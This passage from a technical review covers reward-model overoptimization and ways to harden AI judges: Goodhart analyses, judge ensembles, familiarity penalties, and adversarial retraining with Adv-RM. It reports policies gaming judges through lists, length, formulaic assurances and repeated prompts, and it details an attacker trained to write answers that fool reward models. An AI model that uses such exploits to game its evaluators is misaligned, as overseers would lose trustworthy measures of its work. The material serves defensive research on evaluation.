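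The worst-case error bound from the game-theoretic analysis is a useful compromise because it limits the loss of true score even if the judge has countless small exploits. So in practice, "emptying" the exploitable set should mean removing every exploit larger than some tolerance.

### How large the remaining errors are

A thinned exploitable set may still do great damage if the remaining errors are very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the judge's score as the true score plus an error, and ask how those errors are distributed across the starting policy's outputs. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise they are light-tailed. (People's heights are light-tailed and their wealth is heavy-tailed.)

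Suppose the policy moves a probability of 1/t onto outputs that the judge overrates by at least t. The judge's average score then rises by about 1 or more. If the starting policy gave such outputs with probability q, the cost is roughly

KL ≈ (1/t) × ln(1/(t q)).

If q shrinks exponentially, as e^−t, the KL distance is about 0.95 nats at t = 100 and stays near 1 as t grows. If q shrinks only as 1/t³, the KL distance is about 0.09 nats at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. With heavy tails, then, a policy can raise the judge's score by any amount with almost no KL distance, by producing a tiny number of outputs with enormous scores, while its true score stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but think actual training would more likely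 increase both the score and the KL distance.

The favorable case requires the errors and the true score to be light-tailed and independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true score also has no upper limit, it rises without bound as the KL penalty shrinks, so hard optimization against the judge works even though the judge still makes errors.

Independence is a demanding condition. In one of their examples, true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores outputs exactly if their true scores are below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the mediocre ones in between. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the judge is unbiased. Yet among outputs that the judge scores above 6, mediocre ones outnumber those whose true scores are above 6 by more than a million to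 one. Hardening that only made the judge right on average would not fix this.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real judges have. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best result in 1% of its answers would have moved more than 13 nats from the chat model and raised the judge's average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rare, very large errors.

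Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should prevent overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are dependent, in that the features that earn an undeserved high score also tend to make the output worse.

A judge that scores on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 10, cannot have heavy-tailed errors. But the scale can misrepresent what people want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is clipped to a fixed range, which gives it no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond that range. Similarly, a value judge may give a bad outcome and a catastrophic one the same minimum score.

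### The arithmetic of search

How rare exploits must be depends on how hard the policy searches. If a fraction p of outputs are exploits, the chance that n independent draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n, or approximately 1 − e^(−np).

| Exploits among the outputs | 1,000 draws | 100,000 draws | 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | 99.995% |
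| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

Patching that makes exploits 100 times rarer protects against 100 times as much search. If each round of patching makes exploits ten times rarer and search grows less than tenfold per round, the policy finds exploits less and less often. Patching can then end for practical purposes, even though some exploits always remain. If search grows more than tenfold per round, the policy finds more exploits each round despite the patches.

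A policy that learns can find an exploit in far fewer outputs than random sampling would need. Suppose an exploit combines ten features, each of which appears in one output in ten. If the features are independent, all ten appear together on average once in 10 billion outputs. But if the judge's score rises a little with each feature, the policy can learn them one at a time. If it kept each feature once found, it would need about ten outputs per feature, or 100 in all. A patch that removes this partial credit may therefore help more than one that only lowers the score of the finished exploit.

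Learning makes an exploit more common once the policy has found it. Under a KL penalty of λ per nat, an exploit with starting probability p becomes about as common as ordinary answers when the judge scores it λ ln(1/p) higher. The required advantage is 6.9λ for an exploit that starts at one in 1,000 and 11.5λ for one at one in 100,000, so making an exploit 100 times rarer raises the advantage it needs by only 4.6λ. These figures describe training taken to its limit. In a real run, the policy must produce the exploit, or something that leads towards it, before it can learn to use it.

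Exploit rates measured before training can also be misleading, because training changes the policy's output distribution and may make a once very rare exploit common.

### Arguments for an endless race

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explainer site Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that patching specific bad behaviors tends to produce more of them. Suppose an AI system's objective ranks X highest, and its developers add a penalty meant to exclude X. The next-best option is often X′, the thing most like X that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, a system that aims to make people happy but isn't allowed to give them heroin may find another drug with much the same effect. People sometimes do something similar with laws, replacing a banned practice with one that barely complies.

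*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three preconditions for the problem it describes. The system must be searching for whatever scores well on some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the alternatives near a blocked strategy, and nobody has specified exactly what counts as good. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a person can check every square. Chess meets the second, because nobody can list all the good moves, but fails the third, because the rules specify exactly which final positions win. A judge of mathematical answers with known solutions is closer to chess. A value judge probably meets all three conditions, so results from checkable tasks may make patching look easier than it would be for idealized approval.

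According to the article, the problem returns each time the developers patch the system and its range of possible actions then grows. If the range stopped growing, and the exploits were few enough to find, patching could eventually end. Relabeling also teaches by example, which might generalize better than a fixed penalty. Yudkowsky doubts that examples are enough, because a simple phrase like "low-value" summarizes a very complicated set of distinctions. A language model has already learned many of those distinctions from text, which weakens this objection, but it is less clear that the learned distinctions would remain accurate under strong search.

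The "siren worlds" thought experiment of 2014 is closer to the case of a value judge because it is about outcomes. A malicious AI system designs possible future worlds, and people inspect the designs and build those they approve of. Any inspection is much simpler than a whole world, so the system can design one that seems wonderful but hides enormous suffering. Such a world can also turn up without a designer, because it is already among the possibilities and a wide enough search for the world that best passes inspection may find it. A milder version, the "marketing world", hides nothing terrible but scores highly because it is good at impressing inspectors. Adding checks changes which worlds score highest, but the search then favors worlds that also do well on the added checks.

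This shows that a judge much simpler than the outcomes it evaluates can have exploits, but not how common they are. Suppose one world in a million is good and one in a trillion is a siren. A search of ten million random worlds would almost certainly find a good one and have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a siren. A search of ten trillion would almost certainly include a siren, and would pick it if it had the highest score. The thought experiment therefore supports limiting the search, but its numbers are invented. If sirens were as common as good worlds, a shorter search would find fewer of both in the same proportion.

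### Arguments that the race can end

Exploits may share causes, in which case one patch could remove many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of exploit, each appearing once in a million outputs, together making up one output in 1,000. Patching them one at a time would take 990 patches to reduce that to one in 100,000. But if 99% of them worked because the judge overrated long answers, correcting how it treats length would achieve the same reduction with one patch. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, however, correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization.

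Real exploits may well lie between these extremes. Suppose there are a million kinds, and the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The ten most common kinds would then account for 20% of all exploits, and the 1,000 most common for 52%. Early patches would remove a large share of exploits and later ones very little, so fast initial progress is weak evidence about whether patching will end. Experiments on retraining can measure how far a patch generalizes to other exploits.

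The judge could also give low scores to anything unlike outputs that people have already approved. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends a similar approach, allowing a system only approved types of action instead of forbidding known bad ones. This can remove most exploits at once, but it also rejects good outputs that are unfamiliar.

Limits on optimization may make a perfect judge unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must either prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies or controlling the optimization, or use methods that do not optimize a reward. They recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before deployment. One alternative they mention is the quantilizer, which ranks the starting policy's outputs by the judge's score and picks at random from the top fraction instead of always taking the best.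 If it picks from the top 1%, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so exploits that made up one output in 100,000 make up at most one in 1,000. The developer gives up some possible improvement.

### Whether alignment needs a robust judge

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the goal of an unexploitable judge. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An AI system whose only goal is a high evaluation has a reason to look for outputs that the evaluator overrates, but a system that aims for what the evaluation was supposed to measure does not.

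Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about her opinion of how hard he is working, or make him care about working hard. A clever enough child who cares about her opinion would look for ways to impress her without working, while a child who cares about working hard would see that fooling his mother, or himself, doesn't get the work done. That second child's motivation need not be perfect, just as two people can both care about school while differing on how much good grades matter. On this view, training should produce a system with suitable values of its own, and the judge only has to reward the right things in situations that come up during training.

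One reply is that this moves the difficulty to training, where developers still need a process that gives the system the intended values, and that process can go slightly wrong. If they reward a system for making diamonds but sometimes mistakenly reward it for pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its abilities. For the developers, the result is much like an exploit, although the system is not trying to fool anyone.

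Another reply is that a judge only needs to be robust enough that the policy it judges cannot exploit its errors. The objection may also apply mainly to simple judges that never change. A judge is much harder to fool than a fixed scoring rule facing an unlimited search if it is updated, considers how a plan works as well as what it achieves, and has only a modest range of options to assess.

Turner's distinction eases the requirement, since it is much harder for a judge to be right about every output a policy might conceivably produce than about those it produces in training. But reinforcement learning moves the policy's outputs towards whatever the judge overrates, and this can happen without any intention to deceive. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the true scores still fell. Turner's argument may apply better to how a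 trained system should make decisions than to training a policy heavily on a judge's score, where robustness still matters.

### What hardening leaves in place

Even a successful patch usually leaves the policy's incentive unchanged, because training still rewards any high-scoring output, however the policy achieved the score. Hardening can make exploits rarer or lengthen the path to them without making the remaining ones less rewarding. The policy may then settle on good behavior because the exploits are too hard to reach, and stronger optimization could later reach them.

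Training the judge and policy against each other lets both improve, but it does not give them equal information. The policy can obtain as many of the judge's scores as the developers' compute allows. The judge learns what people want only from labels, and difficult cases may have no agreed label. A more capable judge can generalize further from its labels, but it cannot infer a preference that is missing from both its training data and its general knowledge.

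The judge has one advantage that can grow over time, because developers can keep an archive of every exploit they have found and test each new judge against all of it. To succeed, a policy needs an exploit that no earlier policy used, or one that the judge no longer catches.

The judge doesn't need to be perfect if honest work is easier to learn than exploits and scores higher. This condition fails when the policy cannot do a task honestly, because only exploits can then score well. Letting the policy report that a task is impossible, and checking those reports, would remove some of the incentive to exploit the judge.

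### Telling thinning from emptying

Failing to find exploits does not show that there are none. If a million random outputs contain no exploits, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about three in a million, and a larger or more skillful search might still find some. Developers can learn more by enlarging the search in steps after each patch, for example from 10,000 to 100,000 to a million outputs, and by training a new policy to fool the judge. If the number of exploits found grows in proportion to the size of the random search, the patch has only made them rarer.

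The kinds of exploit matter as well as their number. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next exploit will be of a new kind is the fraction of exploits found so far that are the only one of their kind. If 30 of 100 exploits are, the chance is roughly 30%. If that fraction approaches zero as the search grows, the kinds within that search's reach may be running out. If it stays near 30% after many rounds, the patches are probably fixing one kind after another from a long list. A more direct test of whether exploits share causes is to retrain the judge on some kinds and see whether the kinds left out also become rarer.

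The clearest sign that patching has worked would be a change in the overoptimization curve. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at a distance of α/(2β) from the initial policy. Halving β doubles that distance, so developers may miss the peak because it lies beyond the range they test. If patching has removed the exploits that a policy can reach, the true score should not fall even when a new policy optimizes much harder than the one used in hardening. Checking this requires an independent measure of the true score, and none exists for idealized approval.

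## Experiments: ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Combining several judges, or lowering the reward where they disagree, requires no new labels or list of known exploits. Both methods work less well the more often the judges make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to combine judges

Suppose k judges give output y the scores r₁(y) to r_k(y), with mean m(y) and standard deviation s(y). The usual ways to turn them into one reward are

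mean: m(y)

minimum: the lowest of r₁(y), …, r_k(y)

penalized mean: m(y) − c × s(y),

where c sets the charge for disagreement. Averaging cancels errors that differ between judges. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the error of the mean is smaller than that of one judge by a factor of √k. But one judge that wildly overrates an output can still pull the mean up. The minimum avoids this as long as at least one judge does not overrate the output, though it also gives every judge a veto over good answers. The penalized mean is a compromise whose strictness depends on c.

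Here is an example with three judges and c = 1.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Exploit that fools two judges | 4.0, 3.8, 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 4.0, 3.9, 4.1 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.92 |

The exploit that fools two judges ranks above the honest answer under the mean, but below it under the minimum and the penalized mean. The exploit that fools all three ranks first under every rule. The judges' scores for it agree, so they don't distinguish it from an excellent answer.

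The penalized mean gets the middle row right only if c is above 0.53, and nothing in the formula says what c should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value from the KL penalty, λ per nat. They imagine an adversary that can shift weight towards the judges with the lowest scores but must pay λ for each nat by which it changes the weights. The reward that survives this adversary is

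−λ ln( average of e^(−r/λ) over the judges).

At λ = 1, the adversary moves 94% of the weight in the middle row to the judge that gave 0.5. The exploit's reward falls to 1.53, while the honest answer still gets 1.99. When λ is very large, the adversary can hardly shift any weight and the formula gives the mean. As λ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus variance/(2λ), so a developer who has chosen λ has no separate variance coefficient to tune.

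The case for lowering uncertain rewards depends on this adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without one, in which uncertainty raises the reward, by the same amount if the scores are normally distributed. The adversarial version seems right for a judge that a policy is training against, because the policy tends to move towards the judge's errors. But the variance is hard to estimate from a few judges: with five, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The variance formula can also lower the reward too far. In the middle row at λ = 0.5, it gives −1.10, lower than any judge's score, while the exact formula gives 1.05. The paper contains no experiments, and its default of 1/(2λ) works only if the judges' disagreement is a fair measure of how wrong they may be.

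### Early results

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' setup, but used the variance instead of the standard deviation in the penalty. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true score and all the labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the judges had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five judges that started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

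Under best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter judges, ensembles ended with a true score about 30% higher than single judges did when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The minimum and the penalized mean showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. The plain mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the penalized mean of the judges' scores reduced it, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it over the 3,000 training steps with no notable loss of true score. With a single judge, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, which kept the true score well below what the ensembles reached. With noisy labels, the variance among the judges' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it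 trained on the penalized mean. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting individual judges.

Performance improved noticeably from three judges to four but hardly at all from four to five. Coste and colleagues did not update their judges during policy training, and they left open whether ensembles help as much when developers retrain the judges on fresh data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 judges per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries. The labels for the first two came from human comparisons.

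On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 judges were almost equally accurate. They differed much more on the outputs that optimization selected. When one judge picked the best of several answers, judges fine-tuned from the same pretrained model overrated its choices, and judges with a different pretraining seed scored them significantly lower. The gap did not close as the judges got larger. Two judges with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for the assistant task.

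The usual training loss leaves the overall level of each judge's scores arbitrary, which causes problems when judges are combined. If one of the five judges scored everything 10 points lower than the others, the minimum would nearly always be that judge's score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

For Reddit summaries with the largest judges, best-of-64 sampling beat the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons with a single judge. Averaging the scores of five judges raised this to 87.3% when the judges were fine-tuned from one pretrained model and 90% when they were pretrained separately. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule for combining scores, while the minimum generally did worse.

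During reinforcement learning, a larger evaluator's scores sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This was most common with single judges, still common with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, and rare with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the judges. Scores from a different language model that had not seen the data showed more overoptimization, which suggests that the first evaluator shared some of the judges' errors.

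Even the separately pretrained judges shared exploits. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than other answers. After training, about half the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues think the cause is extrapolation. Judges in an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls, where small differences in training matter, but far from the training data they may all extend the same pattern.

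The source of the true score probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the kind of ensemble does. In Coste and colleagues' study, a gold model supplied both the true score and the training labels, so if it favored long answers, long answers were correct by definition. Human labels can contain patterns that people would not endorse as a rule, and every judge trained on those labels can learn them. The studies also differ partly because Coste and colleagues did not test separately pretrained judges, so they could not measure how many errors judges share through pretraining. This does not explain their better results, since ensembles that share pretraining are the weaker kind.

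### Merging the judges into one

Running five judges on every output takes about five times as much compute as running one. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to get the benefit of several judges with the compute of one by merging them. They copy parts of a language model into eight "experts", train them together on preference data, and then average the experts' weights into one ordinary judge. One expert is always active and has a fixed 75% share of the average. The other seven split the rest in proportions learned from 1,000 preference pairs.

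With a 1.1-billion-parameter judge, the merged versions that used four or six experts at a time generally reached higher true scores than ensembles of four judges under any of the three rules. They also beat an earlier method that averages the weights of separately trained judges, but their true scores still peaked and declined. An unmerged version with six experts had a lower maximum true score, but its score generally kept rising throughout training, so merging may reduce the protection.

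The experiment also has the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, because its "true score" came from a larger model trained on the same preference data as the judges. This design can show that a method delays or raises the peak in the larger model's score, but it cannot detect an error that the larger model also learned. If the policy exploited such an error, both scores would rise together.

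### How many independent judges a panel contains

The number of judges in a panel overstates the protection it gives if their errors are correlated. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, averaging k judges reduces random error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind helps little, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 4.8 for the first panel and 2.6 for the second.

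How well the minimum rule works depends on how often all the judges fail at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of roughly 1,000 test items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If the same share of a policy's outputs fooled all nine judges, a random sample of 100 outputs would include at least one such exploit 99.5% of the time. These were ordinary test items. Training a policy against the panel would probably make unanimous errors more common, because those are the errors that a minimum or a disagreement penalty still rewards.

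A developer may have to give up accuracy to get judges whose errors are more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlation between models that share a developer or a base architecture, which suggests using judges from different suppliers. But it also finds higher correlation between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies.

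Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models" from two vendors and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot separate them. If some of the human labels are wrong, some of the apparent shared errors are not the judges' errors.

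Shared errors may be especially hard to find in value judges. Language models learn what people approve of from much the same text. If that text reflects an opinion that people would give up after more thought, every judge in a panel may reward it, and their agreement will look like confidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. That works for questions with known answers, but nobody has such a set for idealized approval.

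### A crowd of evaluators on school mathematics

School mathematics gives a more reliable true score than a larger reward model does, because anyone can check the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was the log probability that a judge answered "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. In the first experiment, the policy judged its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost as fast as when the researchers trained it on the real answers.

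When they continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was right and repeated statements of the answer. The researchers think these features exploited a tendency in the judge to agree.

They then replaced the single judge with four: the policy itself and frozen copies of three models from other developers. The reward became the average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found formulaic solutions that most of the judges scored highly.

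This is stronger evidence against relying on a panel than it may seem, because averaging logarithms already penalizes dissent. If three judges give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.16. An exploit therefore had to get a high probability from nearly every judge, or at least avoid a very low one from any. However, the judges were small models, and one was the policy itself, which changed during training. A panel of stronger judges might have taken longer to exploit.

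A few known answers helped much more than the extra judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose an exploit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which adds 0.095 to the reward. On a problem where the judge can see that the answer is wrong, the probability might fall to 0.0001, which lowers the reward by about 9. If 1% of problems are like this, the average reward falls by about 0.09, almost enough to cancel the gain. The policy also cannot tell which problems the judge has answers for.

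This result is encouraging for a value judge only if developers can get some labels that are certainly right. An ensemble cannot supply those labels, but developers can use disagreement between judges to find outputs worth labeling, as the retraining method Adv-RM does.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

A developer can measure how far an output is from the outputs on which the judge can be trusted, instead of checking whether several judges disagree. This needs only one judge, and it could catch exploits that every judge overrates for the same reason.

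A KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, but this does not guarantee that the judge's training data include enough similar outputs. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove this for several methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. In their example, the policy chooses among three options. The data cover the best option well but contain only one comparison involving a bad option, and by chance the label favors it. The trained policy then gives the bad option too much weight. With at least 10% probability, the policy loses more than 0.15 in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the dataset. This happens even though the best policy is only a limited KL distance from the starting one. The proof relies on preference data that did not come from the starting policy, which is common in practice.

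*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes an output according to how far its internal features in the judge, the numbers the judge computes the score from, are from those of the starting policy's outputs. The paper derives the penalty from the worst-case error that slightly wrong final weights in the judge could cause. This error can be largest when an output's features differ in directions where the starting policy's features normally vary little. For example, if one feature usually varies by about 1 and another by about 0.1, an output that is 1 away from normal on only the first gets a penalty of 1, while an output that is 1 away on only the second gets a penalty of 10.

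Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second, smaller network to estimate how familiar an answer is. They train it to predict the judge's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. They then subtract its squared prediction error, multiplied by a constant, from the judge's score, because the error is small for familiar answers and large for strange ones. This adds about as much computation as running the judge once more.

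The method was tested with best-of-n sampling up to n = 512, and the chosen answers were checked for correctness. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

| Selection rule | GSM8K: best, then at n = 512 | MATH-500: best, then at n = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best, then at n = 512 |
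|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Judge's score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On the two harder sets, ignoring the judge and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so the judge's score made selection worse. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the penalty favored a short answer in the required format over a long one that did not follow that format.

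The penalty worked best when the small network was not too good at predicting the judge's features. A larger network predicted them more accurately but lowered the judge's accuracy at n = 512, because it also predicted them well for unusual answers. When the small network predicted the features of a random network instead, the best accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the judge's own features.

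The results come from choosing among the starting policy's own answers. Reinforcement learning would also train the policy against the penalty, and the policy could learn outputs that the small network rates as familiar but the judge overrates. Both familiarity penalties also use the starting policy's outputs as a stand-in for the judge's training data. If the judge was trained on other models' outputs, an answer could count as familiar even where the judge's scores are unreliable, much as in Rashidinejad and Tian's example. Any penalty of this kind also lowers the scores of good but unusual answers.

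Ensembles can also be combined with direct training on preference pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies, each on part of the preference data, and computes a reward from each one based on how much more likely an answer is under it than under the starting policy. The method adjusts these rewards to a common level and uses the lowest one for each answer. This protects against errors that appear in only some parts of the data, such as a few labels that are wrong by chance, but not against errors that human raters make consistently, because those appear in every part.

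## Experiments: retraining on outputs that fooled the judge

Averaging judges or penalizing their disagreement leaves each judge's own errors in place. Retraining a judge on relabeled exploits is meant to remove those errors. If developers wait for ordinary policy training to produce the exploits, the policy will already have learned them. Several research groups therefore train a separate model, an attacker, to write outputs that the judge overrates. As in the ensemble experiments, none of their judges scores idealized approval.

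### How Adv-RM finds exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. Its attacker starts as an ordinary chat model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write answers that the judge under attack scores highly and a second judge scores poorly. Let r₁(y) and r₂(y) be the two judges' scores for an answer y, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T be the average score that the first judge gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

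r₁(y) − λ r₂(y), if r₁(y) > T;

r₁(y) minus a large constant, otherwise.

The second line makes any answer scoring below the first judge's average a bad choice. Above that threshold, the first line favors whatever the second judge scores lowest. The researchers set λ, the weight on the second judge's score, between 8 and 12. At λ = 10, a good answer that scores 1.5 with the first judge and 1.0 with the second earns −8.5, while a bad answer that scores 1.0 and −2.0 earns 21.

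In one test, the attack worked much better when its reward included both unequal weights on the two judges and a threshold. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores. An attack counted as a strict success if the first judge scored the answer above average and the answer's true score was about two standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of the training prompts. With equal weights it succeeded on 16%, and without the threshold it never succeeded.

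The researchers then filter the attacker's answers. They keep an answer only if it beats T and if r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Each answer that passes becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair, without a person checking it. The preferred half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the first judge scored above average. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new judge from scratch on the whole set. They then attack the new judge in the same way and repeat the process.

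Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between judges predicts quality. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the true score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers. They conclude that a disagreement penalty may mostly add noise during policy training. Coste and colleagues nevertheless found that such a penalty prevented overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, perhaps because heavy selection also reaches answers on which the judges disagree strongly.

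### Attacks on three strong judges

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models pick the better of two answers. Four people compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, rating 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack succeeded if the judge preferred one answer and the people preferred the other. For comparison, the researchers also rated answers from a policy they had deliberately trained too long against the same judge. They repeated the ratings with two language models.

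| Judge under attack | Adv-RM, rated by people | Overtrained policy, rated by people | Adv-RM, rated by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, rated by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 76% | 82% |

The standard error on the two lower human ratings is 5 to 6 points, so the difference between 83% and 79% means little. But the gap between Adv-RM and the overtrained policy is large for all three judges. In the test with known true scores, overtrained policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A dedicated attacker produces much clearer examples of the judge's errors, which are easier to label.

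People recognized most of the bad answers that had fooled the 70-billion-parameter judge, but Llama 405B recognized only 24% of them (last column). Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule, which counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that the language models may have been fooled too. A developer who used such a model to check a value judge could miss many exploits.

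One of the three judges overrated answers that merely repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers containing nonsense, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Exploits of the Skywork judge transferred weakly to other judges, and exploits did not transfer between the two Nemotron judges.

An ensemble can easily catch an exploit that fools only one judge, but the attack method favors exploits of that kind. Its reward is highest for answers that a second judge scores poorly. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron judge was the second judge in the attacks on both of the others, so the attacker was trained to find exploits that would transfer little to it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like an ensemble, may miss answers that every judge overrates.

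### What retraining changed

After two rounds of retraining, the same attack no longer succeeded. This could mean that few exploits remained, or that this attack could not find the ones that did. An attack that searches for disagreement also fails when both judges make the same mistake. The researchers did not test the retrained judges with a different kind of attack.

Ordinary policy training is a more independent test, because its reward contains no second judge. Bukharin and colleagues trained new policies against the retrained judges. In the experiment with real preference data, the policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional judge. In the experiment with known true scores, the policy's best score was only slightly higher, but it declined much less afterward. Retraining therefore mainly delayed or reduced overoptimization.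 Retraining on randomly chosen answers to other prompts, which requires no attacker, was also a strong baseline, though policy training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

Adding about 1,000 attack pairs gave the best results, and adding more made the trained policy worse. The researchers suspect that the attacker's answers are too alike, so a judge that sees many of them overfits to a few kinds of mistake. If so, more varied attackers might help. A third round brought little further gain.

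Training one conventional judge took 32 GPU hours and training a policy against it took 192, for a total of 224. Each Adv-RM round adds the same amount, with 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new judge. Two rounds therefore tripled the total to 672 hours. Ten rounds would take eleven times as much compute as conventional training.

The improvement hardly showed on RewardBench, where the retrained judge scored 84.0% and the conventional one 83.3%. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have little reason to think the retrained judge was much safer to train against.

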